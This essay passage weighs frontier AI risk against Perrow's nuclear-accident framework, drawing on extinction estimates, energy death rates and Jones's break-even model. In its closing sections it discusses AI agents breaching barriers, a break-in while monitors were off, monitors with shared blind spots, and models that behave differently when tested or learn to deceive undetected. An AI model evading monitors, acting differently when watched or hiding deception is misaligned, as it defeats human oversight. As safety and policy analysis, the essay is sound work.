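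Better managers could not, however, supply the conditions about knowledge and stability. These are missing wherever people build systems more capable than any they have run before, and competition leaves less time to acquire them. The failure is inherent in advancing the frontier at speed, which people could slow down or stop, rather than in AI models themselves. An organization that ran well-understood models for years, under a strict outside demand for safety, might do as well as the carriers. Perrow's third premise is therefore unproven for AI in general, but it reasonably describes any company, however well run, that is racing to build the next frontier model.

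## Weighing the worst accident against the cost of going without

Even if no organization can prevent accidents in the race to the frontier, Perrow would not abandon frontier AI for that reason alone. Under his policy chart, the worst accident must also be terrible, and society must be able to bear going without the technology. Nuclear power is a useful precedent because governments have run reactors, closed them and begun to reopen them, while researchers have counted the deaths and financial costs.

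### The worst accident

The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, but Perrow's chart depends on the worst accident a technology could cause. An AI system could cause what he counted as a catastrophe without threatening everyone. But most of the argument about AI is about human extinction, because even a small chance of it might outweigh very large benefits.

In December 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt to the most advanced AI, published *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay by a former reliability engineer at ExxonMobil. The essay explains that engineers look for the worst credible scenario, which at a refinery could be an exploding reactor but not a meteor strike. The author takes human extinction as the worst credible scenario for AI and compares its likelihood with the limits people have set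 on other risks.

| Risk | Chance | Counted over | Who is at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hazard at a well-run American refinery | Limit of roughly 1 in 10,000 for a single death | One year | Mostly workers |
| A NASA flight with a crew | Limit of 1 in 270 for losing the crew | One mission | Astronauts |
| An atomic bomb igniting the atmosphere | Limit of 3 in 1,000,000 | The whole project | Everyone |
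| Human extinction from AI | Median estimate of 5 to 10 percent | The whole field | Everyone |

Some scientists on the Manhattan Project worried that a nuclear explosion might set off a reaction in the air that would kill all life on Earth. The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly set a personal limit, deciding to leave the project if the chance was higher than three in a million. The essay's source for this story is second-hand, from online material for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

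These figures cover different periods and different numbers of people, so comparing them takes care. If the 5 percent chance of extinction is spread evenly over twenty years, the risk in any one year is about 0.26 percent. For an individual, this is 26 times the refinery limit, which is close to an average American's yearly risk of dying in a car crash. But the refinery limit concerns one death, and extinction would mean about eight billion. The AI risk therefore amounts to about 20 million expected deaths a year, 200 billion times the 0.0001 allowed under the refinery limit. A person thinking only of their own safety would use the smaller ratio, but Perrow gave most weight to bystanders and future generations, so he would have to use at least the larger one.

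NASA's limit is a poor guide for AI because astronauts volunteer and know the danger. About 1 percent of crewed flights have failed, nearly three times the limit. Compton's limit is the closest comparison, since he was also considering a single gamble with everyone's life. A 5 percent risk is about 17,000 times his limit. He was willing to let Nazi Germany get the bomb first rather than exceed it, even though he thought stopping would do enormous harm. But his colleagues understood the physics well enough to calculate the chance of catastrophe, and nobody can do that for AI.

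The MIRI essay concedes that it compares the total risk from a whole field with yearly risks from single projects, and that it ignores both the benefits of AI and the lives of future people. These are large gaps, but the risks differ enough in size to leave room for a good deal of error. The essay guesses that an international ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, would cut the risk by a factor of ten to a hundred, and that a huge investment in alignment research would cut it by another factor of ten. Starting from 5 percent, this would leave a risk between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 20,000, still at least 17 times Compton's limit.

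The Stanford economist Charles Jones reports in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025) that the survey behind the 5 to 10 percent covered more than 2,500 researchers who had published in leading AI outlets, and that their mean answer was above 10 percent. A mean above the median suggests that a minority gave much higher figures. For his own calculations, Jones assumed a 1 percent risk over the next decade or so, which he considered conservative.

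Newer estimates come from individuals. In September 2026 the Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 percent, although he judged current models to be low-risk. In November the AI researcher Paul Christiano told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years," Forbes Australia reported. His warning is not directly comparable with the survey, because a takeover need not kill everyone. Both men work on AI safety, a field that people who expect little danger have less reason to enter. Their statements show that some well-informed people are very worried, but not that experts in general have raised their estimates.

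### The case against the numbers

Some critics think all such estimates are baseless. A refinery engineer who gives a valve a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a year has records of many similar valves and a detailed understanding of how they fail. Nobody has a record of civilizations that built superintelligence, or a tested theory of what it would do. On this view, the survey collected opinions and expressed them as percentages. The median was 5 percent under one wording of the question and 10 percent under another, which suggests that many respondents had no firm figure in mind. People who are good at building AI may also have no special skill at forecasting its effects. An expected death toll calculated by multiplying these percentages by eight billion lives may look decisive, but it is no better founded than the percentages themselves.

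Testing may improve these guesses less than it does in other industries. The MIRI essay distinguishes evident failures, such as a flat tyre on the road, from hidden ones, such as a flat spare tyre that the driver discovers only when they need it. Engineers learn mostly from evident failures. A developer who trains a model to pass tests for deception may instead teach it to deceive without being caught, which turns an evident failure into a hidden one. A model's clean test results are then weaker evidence of safety than a valve's clean record.

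Defenders of estimates reply that companies should estimate the risk even when they are uncertain about it. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, reviews the safety policies that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published by early 2025. None of the five policies stated how much residual risk (the risk left after all precautions) the company would accept, or set out a plan for estimating it. The paper argues that a company should state its best guess and revise it as it learns more. A company that trains its next model has in effect judged the risk acceptable, and outsiders can't examine that judgement unless the company publishes an estimate.

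Insurance pricing could make these guesses more disciplined. In *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) points out that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. This would produce better estimates of what a given disaster would cost. It would do much less to establish how likely extinction is, because insurers would never have to pay a claim for it and so would have little financial reason to estimate its probability accurately.

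The critics are right that nobody should treat 5 percent as a measured failure rate. But that doesn't show the risk is negligible, which would be another estimate in need of support. The dispute matters less for Perrow's fourth premise, which concerns how bad the worst accident would be and so requires only that the scenario be credible. Weighing the risk against the benefits of AI requires a probability as well.

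### The record of nuclear power

Nuclear power has killed far fewer people than Perrow's call to abandon it four decades ago might suggest. Our World in Data's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?* estimates deaths from accidents and air pollution per terawatt-hour of electricity, about what 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year.

| Source | Deaths per terawatt-hour |
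|---|---|
| Coal | 25 |
| Oil | 18 |
| Gas | 3 |
| Hydropower | 1.3 |
| Wind | 0.04 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 |
| Solar | 0.02 |

The nuclear figure assumes 433 deaths from Chernobyl and 2,314 from Fukushima. People dispute these tolls, but the ranking does not depend on them. Nuclear plants produced about 96,900 terawatt-hours between 1965 and 2021. They would have had to kill about 290,000 people in that time to match the death rate of gas, and about 2.4 million to match that of coal. The figures for fossil fuels are probably too low, because they come from European plants with good pollution controls and from older research on the effects of dirty air. Our World in Data estimates that the true global rates could be four to nine times higher.

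Perrow would object that an average to date leaves out the accident that hasn't happened yet, and the same data partly support him. The 1975 failure of China's Banqiao Dam killed about 171,000 people and accounts for nearly all the deaths from hydropower. Without it, the rate would be 0.04, about the same as for wind. A technology can have an excellent record until a single event ruins it. But Banqiao is awkward for Perrow, since he considered dams simple systems that do not have the kind of accident his theory is about.

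Official forecasts of nuclear accidents are hard to check against the record. According to the Columbia review of *Normal Accidents*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimated in 1985 that there was at least a fifty percent chance of an accident worse than Three Mile Island by 2005. No American plant had one, but this doesn't refute the forecast, because an event with an even chance often fails to happen.

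### What Germany paid to stop

Germany's nuclear phase-out comes close to a real test of Perrow's advice. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the country closed eight of its seventeen reactors almost at once, and it closed the last one in April 2023. In the working paper *The Private and External Costs of Germany’s Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) estimated the cost of the closures up to 2017. They trained a machine learning model on hourly data from power plants and used it to predict how much each plant would have generated every hour if the reactors had stayed open.

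The phase-out reduced nuclear output by an average of 53.2 terawatt-hours a year. Hard coal replaced 28.5 of these, imports 10.2 and gas 8.3. The extra pollution killed more than 1,100 people a year. In total, the phase-out cost about $12.2 billion a year, including $8.7 billion from air pollution deaths, $1.8 billion from climate damage and $1.6 billion from higher operating costs. The working paper estimated that it saved only $0.2 billion a year in accident risk and nuclear waste.

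The death toll is plausible, since the extra hard coal and gas alone would kill about 740 people a year at the rates in the table above. The dollar cost is less certain. A second method, using readings from pollution monitors near the plants, put the cost of the deaths at about half as much. Valuing each life at $3 million instead of $7.9 million cut the total to $6.4 billion. The published version, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), lowered the estimate to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, still mostly from pollution deaths.

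The working paper cites estimates that Fukushima will cost between $330 billion and $750 billion over forty years. The phase-out costs $12.4 billion a year before the savings, so to pay for itself it would have to prevent an accident of that size at the closed German reactors once every 27 to 60 years. At the lowest published cost of the phase-out and the highest cost of Fukushima, preventing one accident in about two centuries would be enough. Jarvis and colleagues conclude that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the phase-out worthwhile.

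Even so, 81 percent of Germans supported the phase-out in a 2015 survey. Deschenes (2022), in *Out of phase*, suggests this is because people can see and remember a nuclear accident, whereas nobody can trace a particular death from lung or heart disease to a particular power plant. This is a fair explanation, but some supporters may have shared Perrow's values and preferred many scattered deaths to a small chance of losing a region. The cost estimate measures the consequences of that preference but cannot show that it was wrong.

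### The return to Three Mile Island

American policy has moved the other way. Unit 1 at Three Mile Island, beside the reactor that melted, ran until its owner shut it down in 2019. Constellation, which owns it now, plans to restart it in 2027 as the Christopher Crane Clean Energy Center. World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026), from the industry's own news service, reports that federal regulators finished their environmental review in September 2026 and found no significant impact. Constellation has a $1 billion federal loan but still needs changes to its licence, and it hopes to run the reactor until 2054.

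Local people are still concerned about the plant, according to The Express' *Concern persists as former Three Mile Island nuclear plant progresses* (2026), but its restart is part of a wider return to nuclear power. Larson (2026), in *Nuclear Plant Restarts Show What Government Can Do With a Clear Mandate*, counts three closed American plants that are being brought back into service. Italy had a policy of phasing out nuclear power, but its Senate approved a return to it in September 2026. Some of the demand comes from companies that build AI. Walton (2026), in *Constellation, Google strike 890-MW nuclear deal in PJM*, reports that Google and Amazon signed twenty-year contracts within about a week of each other, supporting almost 1.1 gigawatts of nuclear expansion.

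This shows that the cost of going without a technology can rise. It does not prove that Perrow misjudged the danger, since governments can take bad risks. He wrote when American utilities had plenty of spare capacity, and they now have large customers willing to commit to nuclear power for twenty years. Because his verdict depended on cheap alternatives, it has to be revised when those alternatives become expensive.

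### The pollution Perrow left out

Perrow's exclusion of routine pollution matters most when assessing the alternatives to nuclear power. In the book he suggested that society could turn to "solar power or safe coal-fired plants," and wrote that these have no catastrophic potential. A coal plant may be safe from catastrophic accidents, but if coal replaces 100 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity a year, the table implies about 2,500 deaths annually, or 100,000 over forty years. The chart should include those deaths in the cost of alternatives.

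Leaving out the harm from the fossil fuels that replace nuclear power is worse by Perrow's own values, since their smoke harms bystanders and their carbon dioxide harms future generations. Germany's nuclear phase-out added about 36 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions a year.

Perrow's verdict is easier to defend when clean power replaces nuclear. If solar supplies the same 100 terawatt-hours, expected deaths fall from about three a year to two, and the risk of the worst nuclear accident is gone. The remaining cost is the money needed to supply power when the sun isn't shining. The omission therefore weakens his 1984 advice, which relied on idle plants that mostly burned fossil fuels, much more than it weakens the case for closing a reactor in a country with ample renewable power.

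The same mistake is possible with AI. A critic who considers only accidents would leave out the people who die of diseases that better AI might have helped to cure. The comparison should also include harms from AI that works as intended, such as lost jobs, which a supporter who considers only cures would overlook.

### Three ways of going without AI

"Giving up AI" can mean several things, and their costs are very different.

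| What society gives up | What it keeps | What it loses | Which risks it avoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Today's models and better ones below that level | The chance of extremely fast growth and medical progress | Most of the extinction risk that researchers worry about |
| All further frontier training | Today's models, and new uses for them | Also the ordinary gains from the next few generations | Also accidents while developers train and test stronger models |
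| Existing models | Older software and human labour | Also services that people already rely on | Also accidents and misuse involving today's models |

Withdrawing existing models would cause the most certain losses and, if Hubinger is right that they are low-risk, do the least to prevent extinction. Forgoing superintelligence would do the most to prevent extinction, and its losses are the least certain. Nobody would lose anything they have now, but people would sacrifice possible benefits that are enormous. Stopping frontier training falls in between, and its losses would grow with time. If businesses need decades to absorb a new technology, as the Knight Institute's essay predicts, they could keep finding uses for present models for years.

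Nuclear power is easier to replace than superintelligence would be. Solar panels produce the same electricity as reactors, but nothing else would do everything that people hope superintelligence would do. Human scientists with specialised software could still make many of the same discoveries more slowly. Much of the harm from going without superintelligence is therefore delay, which is serious for people who would die waiting for a treatment.

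Developers also argue that if one country stops, another will take the benefits. Perrow met this argument in the 1980s, when American investors in genetic engineering warned that strict safety rules would make them lose the market to Japan. According to the Columbia reviewer, he replied that the public would get the same benefits whether it bought the products from American or Japanese firms. This is largely true of an AI tutor or a new drug. Perrow's reply is weak for military uses, and it fails for an accident that could kill everyone, because buying from a foreign firm doesn't protect the buyer from that firm's mistakes.

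### The break-even risk

A simple formula brings the two axes together. Let V1 be the value of the future with AI if humanity survives, and V0 the value of the future without it. Let p be the chance that AI kills everyone, and give that outcome a value of zero. Going ahead is then worth (1 − p) × V1 on average. This is more than V0 only if

p < 1 − V0/V1.

If AI would make the future 5 percent better, the break-even risk is 1 − 1/1.05, or about 4.8 percent. If it would make the future 25 percent better, the break-even risk is 20 percent. A future twice as good would justify a risk of up to 50 percent, and one ten times as good up to 90 percent. People who accept this formula and describe AI's benefits as almost limitless are therefore committed to accepting almost any risk of extinction.

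V0 depends on which of the three things society gives up. If the proposal is to give up only superintelligence, V0 should include everything that present models and their modest successors can do. Comparing superintelligence with a world without any AI makes V0 too small and the acceptable risk too large.

The formula also assumes that society must decide now, once and for all. Suppose waiting ten years would cut the risk from 5 percent to 2 percent but lose a fraction c of the value of the future with AI. Waiting is better if 0.98 × (1 − c) is greater than 0.95, so c must be below about 3 percent. A short delay could easily meet this condition if the future is long, but a patient who has five years to live and doesn't care about later centuries would still object to it.

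### What extra consumption is worth

The comparison now depends on how much better AI could make life. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, models this with a utility function, a standard tool in economics that converts what people consume into a measure of how well off they are. His results vary greatly with one number, γ (gamma), which sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. When γ is 2 or more, each doubling adds less than the one before, and total well-being can never pass a ceiling.

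Jones starts from American figures. Policymakers value a year of life at about $250,000, and average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. If today's consumption is 1 and γ is 2, well-being is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption, so today it equals 6. Doubling consumption raises it to 6.5, a tenfold rise brings it to 6.9, and infinite consumption would bring it only to 7. People in rich countries already have most of the well-being that money can buy, so they could lose far more of it than higher consumption could add.

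Jones calculates V0 and V1 by adding up well-being over time. He assumes that consumption grows at a rate g of 2 percent a year without AI and 10 percent with it. He also discounts the future by 1 percent a year and assumes that 1 percent of people die each year, for a combined rate r of 2 percent. With γ at 2, total well-being is 7/r − 1/(r + g). This gives 350 − 25, or 325, without AI and 350 − 8.3, or about 341.7, with it. The total is only about 5 percent higher with AI, even though consumption grows five times as fast. The break-even risk is therefore 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9 percent.

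The answer changes if AI also saves lives. Suppose it halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years on average instead of 100. The combined rate then falls to 1.5 percent, V1 rises to about 458, and the break-even risk rises to 29 percent. The ceiling on consumption doesn't limit the value of a longer life, because a longer life adds whole years of well-being, which are also what extinction would take away.

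| Value of γ | Growth of 10% a year | Growth of 10% and half the death rate | Infinite consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

Each percentage is the highest one-time risk of extinction that would be worth taking. The survey median of 5 to 10 percent is too high for growth alone if γ is 2 or 3, but well within the limit if AI would also double the human lifespan. So whether to go ahead depends largely on the medical gains, and on whether society needs superintelligence to get them. If ordinary research and specialised models would eventually halve the death rate, that improvement belongs in V0 too. With γ at 2, V0 then rises to about 438, and the break-even risk falls back to 4.3 percent. This assumes the improvement would come just as soon without superintelligence. The longer it would take, the higher the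 acceptable risk.

Small differences in the risk can also reverse the answer. In a simpler version of the model, Jones supposes that each year of using AI raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a fixed chance of extinction. Using the AI is worthwhile as long as the ratio of growth to risk is greater than the value of a year of life, which starts at six years of consumption. If the risk is 1 percent a year, the ratio is ten. With γ at 1, society should use the AI for 40 years, which multiplies consumption by 55 and carries a one in three chance of extinction. With γ at 2, it should stop after about four and a half years, at a total risk of 4 percent. If the risk is 2 percent a year, the ratio is five, and society should not start at all. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up." Experts cannot reliably tell 1 percent from 2 percent, so the model is more useful for showing what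 the decision depends on than for making it.

Giving more weight to the future doesn't always favour caution either. When Jones lowered the discount rate in the case of infinite consumption, the acceptable risk fell to 3.1 percent with γ at 2, because extinction would destroy a longer and more valuable future. But when he also let AI halve the death rate, the acceptable risk rose above 90 percent. This increase comes partly from adding up the well-being of everyone alive, since longer lives mean more people if births are unchanged. Someone who doesn't think a larger population makes the world better would accept much less risk.

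Jones leaves out several things that would lower the acceptable risk. Spending on safety might reduce the danger, and it may be best to wait until the danger has fallen. He also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10 percent of the population, while many people think extinction is much worse. Houlden added the option of a pause to Jones's model in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*. After correcting an error in the code in August 2025, Houlden reported that pausing for some time is the best choice in certain cases.

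The model also implies that poor people should be more willing to gamble than rich people, because they gain far more from extra consumption. The people deciding how fast to build AI are mostly rich people in rich countries, who, according to the model, have the least to gain from faster growth in their own consumption. But the owners of an AI company may also value power, prestige or being first, which the model doesn't include.

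### Perrow's objection to the arithmetic

Perrow would have disliked this kind of weighing. The Columbia review of *Normal Accidents* quotes his attack on cost-benefit analysis for treating "the dollar as the ultimate solvent of all things social." He was indignant that Ford had weighed the price of a safer fuel tank in its Pinto car against the value of the lives the tank would save. He also distrusted the experts who assess risks, because he thought their findings too often favoured what powerful people in government and business already wanted to do.

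Both complaints apply to calculations about AI. Nobody can measure V1, and the companies selling AI have an incentive to describe it as enormous. A planner who uses the formula also adds up gains and losses across the whole population, so a large benefit to some people can outweigh the deaths of others who never agreed to the risk. A refinery worker can look for another job, but people exposed to the risks of AI may have no such way out. Calculating a break-even risk of 29 percent does not establish who has the right to accept that risk for everyone else.

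The usual reply is that refusing to calculate does not avoid the trade-off. Perrow also weighed costs against benefits in his chart, impressionistically by his own account, and he left out thousands of deaths a year from coal smoke. Counting deaths per terawatt-hour would have revealed them. A written calculation also lets critics find the assumption they reject and see how much the result depends on it. Anyone who thinks that 10 percent growth is unrealistic, or that γ should be 3, can change the number in Jones's model and recalculate.

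Cost-benefit analysis also doesn't always support what powerful people want to do. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism’s Limited Role* that the standard methods already imply that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, even without giving special weight to the distant future. Jones reaches a similar result in his 2025 paper. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's economic output per head. Allowing for the possibility that the money might achieve little, he finds that in most cases the country should spend at least 1 percent of its output every year, or about $850 per person, on reducing the risk from AI.

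In a response to that paper, the economist Danial Lashkari stressed how uncertain its inputs are, but said researchers should not abandon important problems for lack of data. Perrow could accept this and still ask who supplies the inputs. His suspicion of experts is a good reason to have people outside the AI companies estimate the risk and the benefits, and to make the companies publish their own estimates too. It is a weaker reason to avoid estimates altogether, because the companies would then keep making the same decision in private.

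## Choosing between abandoning, restricting and tolerating

Perrow put only some marine transport under "restrict", because a ship with an explosive cargo can do far more harm than one without. AI requires similar distinctions, because a chat model and a superintelligence differ on both axes of his chart. A single verdict on "AI" would be wrong about at least one of them.

### Four placements

These placements are based on the scores for complexity and coupling and the estimates of risk and cost. They are as impressionistic as Perrow's.

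| Kind of AI | Catastrophic potential | Cost of going without | Verdict | A change of assumption that would move it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing chat models | Fairly low | High: people already rely on them | Tolerate and improve | If institutions act on answers unchecked: restrict |
| Large groups of agents | High | Moderate: fewer agents could do the work more slowly | Restrict | If fewer agents could do nearly as much: abandon |
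| AI that automates AI research | High to extreme | Moderate: people would do the research more slowly | Restrict | If people can no longer judge what it builds: abandon |
| Superintelligence | Extreme | Uncertain: mostly delay | Abandon | If nothing else could bring the main benefits: restrict |

Existing chat models can be tolerated, assuming somebody reads an answer before acting on it. If Hubinger is right that current models are low-risk, the worst accident may be one error repeated in many places. Suppose hundreds of hospitals use the same model to suggest doses, staff have stopped checking it, and it gets one drug wrong. The deaths could pass Perrow's threshold of 100 before anyone noticed a pattern. He would then have reason to restrict models that prescribe, but not models that draft letters. Deliberate misuse needs a separate judgement because his test covers only accidents.

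Large groups of agents score higher because they can act on other people's systems. The agents that broke into Hugging Face injured nobody, but nothing about their methods limited them to targets where a break-in is harmless. Restricting large groups is the right choice if their work is valuable and hard to get another way. If ten agents under close review could do nearly as much as a thousand, society would lose little by giving up the thousand.

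Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks going without powerful AI would have serious consequences. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, he argues that people will need aligned AI to secure infrastructure and stop rogue agents in real time, though he adds that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness". His argument depends on somebody else running dangerous agents. Like the case for keeping nuclear weapons, it is much stronger against one party giving up powerful AI alone than against everyone giving it up together.

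Most of the catastrophic potential of AI that automates AI research comes from the systems it might build. Restricting it makes sense only while people can judge whether a new system is safe, since holding changes for review achieves nothing if the reviewers can't understand them. Without that ability, the better choice under Perrow's test would be to abandon the automation and leave the research to people, because the main loss would be time.

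For superintelligence, "abandon" means not building it. This verdict assumes that extinction is a credible worst case, that nobody has a design that would rule it out, and that we would get most of the benefits in other ways after a tolerable delay. The assumption about benefits is the easiest to dispute, and changing it alone can change the verdict. In Jones's model, the highest acceptable risk of extinction falls from about 29 percent to about 4 percent if ordinary research could halve the death rate as soon as superintelligence would. The AI researchers' median estimate of the risk is between those two figures.

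Read literally, Perrow's chart could place superintelligence under "tolerate and improve", because he put technologies there when the cost of alternatives was high enough, however bad their accidents. That is reasonable when people survive the accidents and can learn from them. But nobody would be left to improve superintelligence if it killed everyone, so a high cost of alternatives could at most justify allowing it under strict limits.

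### Redesign before abandonment

Perrow's test also requires looking for a safer design before abandoning a technology. Maas thinks AI offers more room for this than a nuclear plant does, because developers can configure it in many more ways, though he calls his proposals largely speculative. He would loosen coupling or reduce opacity wherever possible, and limit a system's speed and autonomy outside its intended setting. He also wants shared incident reports and designs varied enough that one flaw doesn't bring down every system. He warns against relying only on a human supervisor, who may serve mainly as someone to blame.

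Looser coupling helps most with groups of agents. In the earlier example, 700 agents face three barriers, each of which stops 99 percent of attempts. If the agents share everything they learn, they have a 99.7 percent chance of getting past all three. If the developer instead splits them into 70 groups of ten that cannot communicate with each other, each group has a 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6 percent, chance of getting past any one barrier and a 0.09 percent chance of getting past all three. The chance that at least one of the 70 groups succeeds is about 6 percent. The developer keeps all 700 agents and loses only the teamwork between groups. This works only if the separation holds, and at OpenAI it did not.

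Limits on speed have a precedent in finance. After the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too sharply. A pause gives people time to catch an error even if they don't yet understand it. Making systems less opaque shortens the time people need to work out what went wrong, but this helps little when agents finish before anyone has begun to read what they did.

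Varied designs make some shared reports less useful. According to *Normal Accidents*, the nuclear industry learned slowly partly because its reactors differed so much that experience with one was little help with the next. If AI companies built very different systems, a flaw in one would be less likely to appear in the others, but the other companies would also learn less from a report about it. Reports about how staff missed a warning would still be useful to everyone.

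David Robinson, formerly of OpenAI, wants developers to copy aviation and nuclear power. His October 2026 essay in *The Atlantic* calls for layers of redundant safeguards, so that "the occasional and inevitable human error does not open a door to disaster," according to *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*, a news-agency account in Japan Today.

Such layers have both failed and worked at nuclear plants. At Indian Point in New York in 1980, a light warned of high water in the sumps, but staff assumed for several days that the light was faulty. One of the two pumps had a blown fuse and the other a stuck float. About 100,000 gallons of water collected, covering the lowest nine feet of the reactor vessel. At Three Mile Island, the containment building withstood the hydrogen explosion. Its builders had made it unusually strong because an airport was nearby. A concrete shell works without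 anyone switching it on or interpreting a signal. The closest equivalent for AI may be a test computer with no connection to any outside network, and Robinson's proposal is most convincing for layers of that kind.

Other remedies accept that accidents will happen and try to limit the damage. The DuPont family's old gunpowder mills on the Brandywine River had massive stone walls on three sides, with a light roof and a thin front wall facing the water. When the powder exploded, the debris flew into the river and the neighbouring mills survived. Perrow admired the idea but thought modern chemical plants were too large and too close to cities to copy it.

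In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor propose something similar for society as a whole, which they call resilience. It means acting before harm occurs so that people can limit the harm and recover from it. Their examples include early warning systems, whistleblower protection, mandatory reporting of harmful events, and help for software developers who want to use AI for defence. They expect these measures to be useful however AI develops.

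Narayanan and Kapoor also favour open models, competition and several regulators instead of one, but concede that all of these could make a superintelligence harder to control. Concentrating powerful AI in a few companies might help contain a superintelligence, but it creates single points of failure and gives those companies great power. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think compromise between the two camps is unlikely to work. They recommend pursuing openness cautiously and being ready to change course.

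Resilience is a good policy for chat models and for most accidents with agents, because people would survive to recover from them. It cannot replace a decision about superintelligence, since recovery is impossible after extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that superintelligence, as people usually describe it, is incoherent. Their case for resilience as the main response to catastrophic risk depends heavily on that claim.

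### Safeguards that cause accidents

Perrow warns that a safety device added in a redesign can itself fail and interact with other parts. His best-known example is a zirconium sheet that the builders of the Fermi reactor added because an official safety committee insisted on it. The sheet tore loose and blocked the flow of molten sodium, the reactor's coolant. Four fuel assemblies were damaged, and two of them welded together.

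The operators had no procedure for such an accident. Some investigators suggested that the operators had made errors, but shutting the reactor down sooner might have damaged it further by cooling it suddenly.

Perrow classed this accident as a component failure accident, and better fastening would probably have prevented it. It shows that a safeguard can start an accident, which is a good reason to examine each safeguard, but it does not show that safeguards do more harm than good.

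A safeguard that people seldom need can fail without anyone noticing. Perrow describes this problem in a valve that stops liquid from flowing backwards between two tanks. The liquid nearly always flows the right way, so the valve can sit open for years while it corrodes or collects debris. When the flow reverses, the valve may not close, or it may close and then stick shut.

Maas points out that monitoring software, automatic shutdowns and tripwires add parts that can break without anyone noticing or react unexpectedly. They can also make people trust a system too much and take greater risks with it. AI systems that monitor other AI systems can cause all of these problems.

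Flaws that monitors share weaken them more as a group than flaws unique to each. Suppose each of three monitors misses 10 percent of harmful acts. If the misses are independent, all three miss the same act only 0.1 percent of the time. If half of each monitor's misses come from a blind spot common to all three, that figure rises to about 5 percent, fifty times as high.

Unlike molten sodium, an agent can also respond to its monitor. Robinson warns that models are getting better at recognizing tests and may behave differently afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor are more hopeful, arguing that progress in AI also improves the detection of deception, and that defenders have an advantage because they can examine the inside of the system they are watching.

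The danger a monitor adds depends largely on what it can do. A program that only reads records and alerts a person can miss things or waste time, but it can't easily damage anything. A program that can change code or permissions is part of the system it is meant to protect, as the zirconium sheet was. Automatic stops fall in between. In 1980 a janitor's shirt caught on a circuit breaker at the North Anna plant in Virginia and cut power to the control rods. The reactor shut itself down as designed, and customers paid several hundred thousand dollars for the interruption. A false alarm that stops an AI test would usually cost much less, but one that switched off a model in use at hospitals could hurt people.

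The July break-in, which went unnoticed while OpenAI's monitors were off, is a much stronger argument for using monitors than the Fermi reactor accident is against them. Developers can make monitors safer by building them from different models, allowing them only to raise alerts or stop the AI, and regularly planting fake incidents to check that they still work. These precautions support restricting agents. They help much less with superintelligence, which might find a blind spot that the tests didn't reveal.

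### Recombinant DNA

Biologists have twice had to choose between restricting a line of research and giving it up. The earlier case was recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. In 1974 leading researchers asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments, partly because they feared creating bacteria that resisted antibiotics or carried genes from tumour viruses. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments, such as more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside them. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued rules for the research it funded. It relaxed them over the following years as researchers gained experience and the feared accidents did not happen.

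In 1984, Perrow put DNA research in his "restrict" category. Restriction could work because the danger varied from one experiment to another. Researchers could start with the safest work and learn from it before moving on to riskier experiments. The government also paid for much of the research and could withhold grants from anyone who broke the rules.

Agents partly fit this pattern. A developer can keep them on isolated machines, study what they do and widen their access in stages. But private companies pay for frontier AI, so no public funder has the same control over its developers. Evidence from the early stages is also less reliable for agents than for weakened bacteria, because agents may behave better when they are being tested.

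### Mirror life

The later case, mirror bacteria, ended in a call to stop. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had hoped to make one, argued in *Science* that nobody should. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) explains that immune systems recognize microbes largely by the shape of their molecules and might barely respond to mirror ones. The viruses that infect ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria. Mirror versions of common bacteria such as *E. coli* could probably find food, because the ordinary versions can grow on simple nutrients that have no handedness. The scientists could not rule out lethal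 infections across a large share of plant and animal species, including humans.

They also considered the kind of precaution that had worked after Asilomar. Engineers could make a mirror bacterium depend on a nutrient that exists only in the laboratory. But the bacterium might evolve out of that dependence, and someone who had it could remove the safeguard fairly easily. Treatments might protect some people and crops, but nobody could spread them through every ecosystem. The benefits of making mirror bacteria are also small. Mirror molecules may make long-lasting drugs, but chemists can produce them without a living mirror cell.

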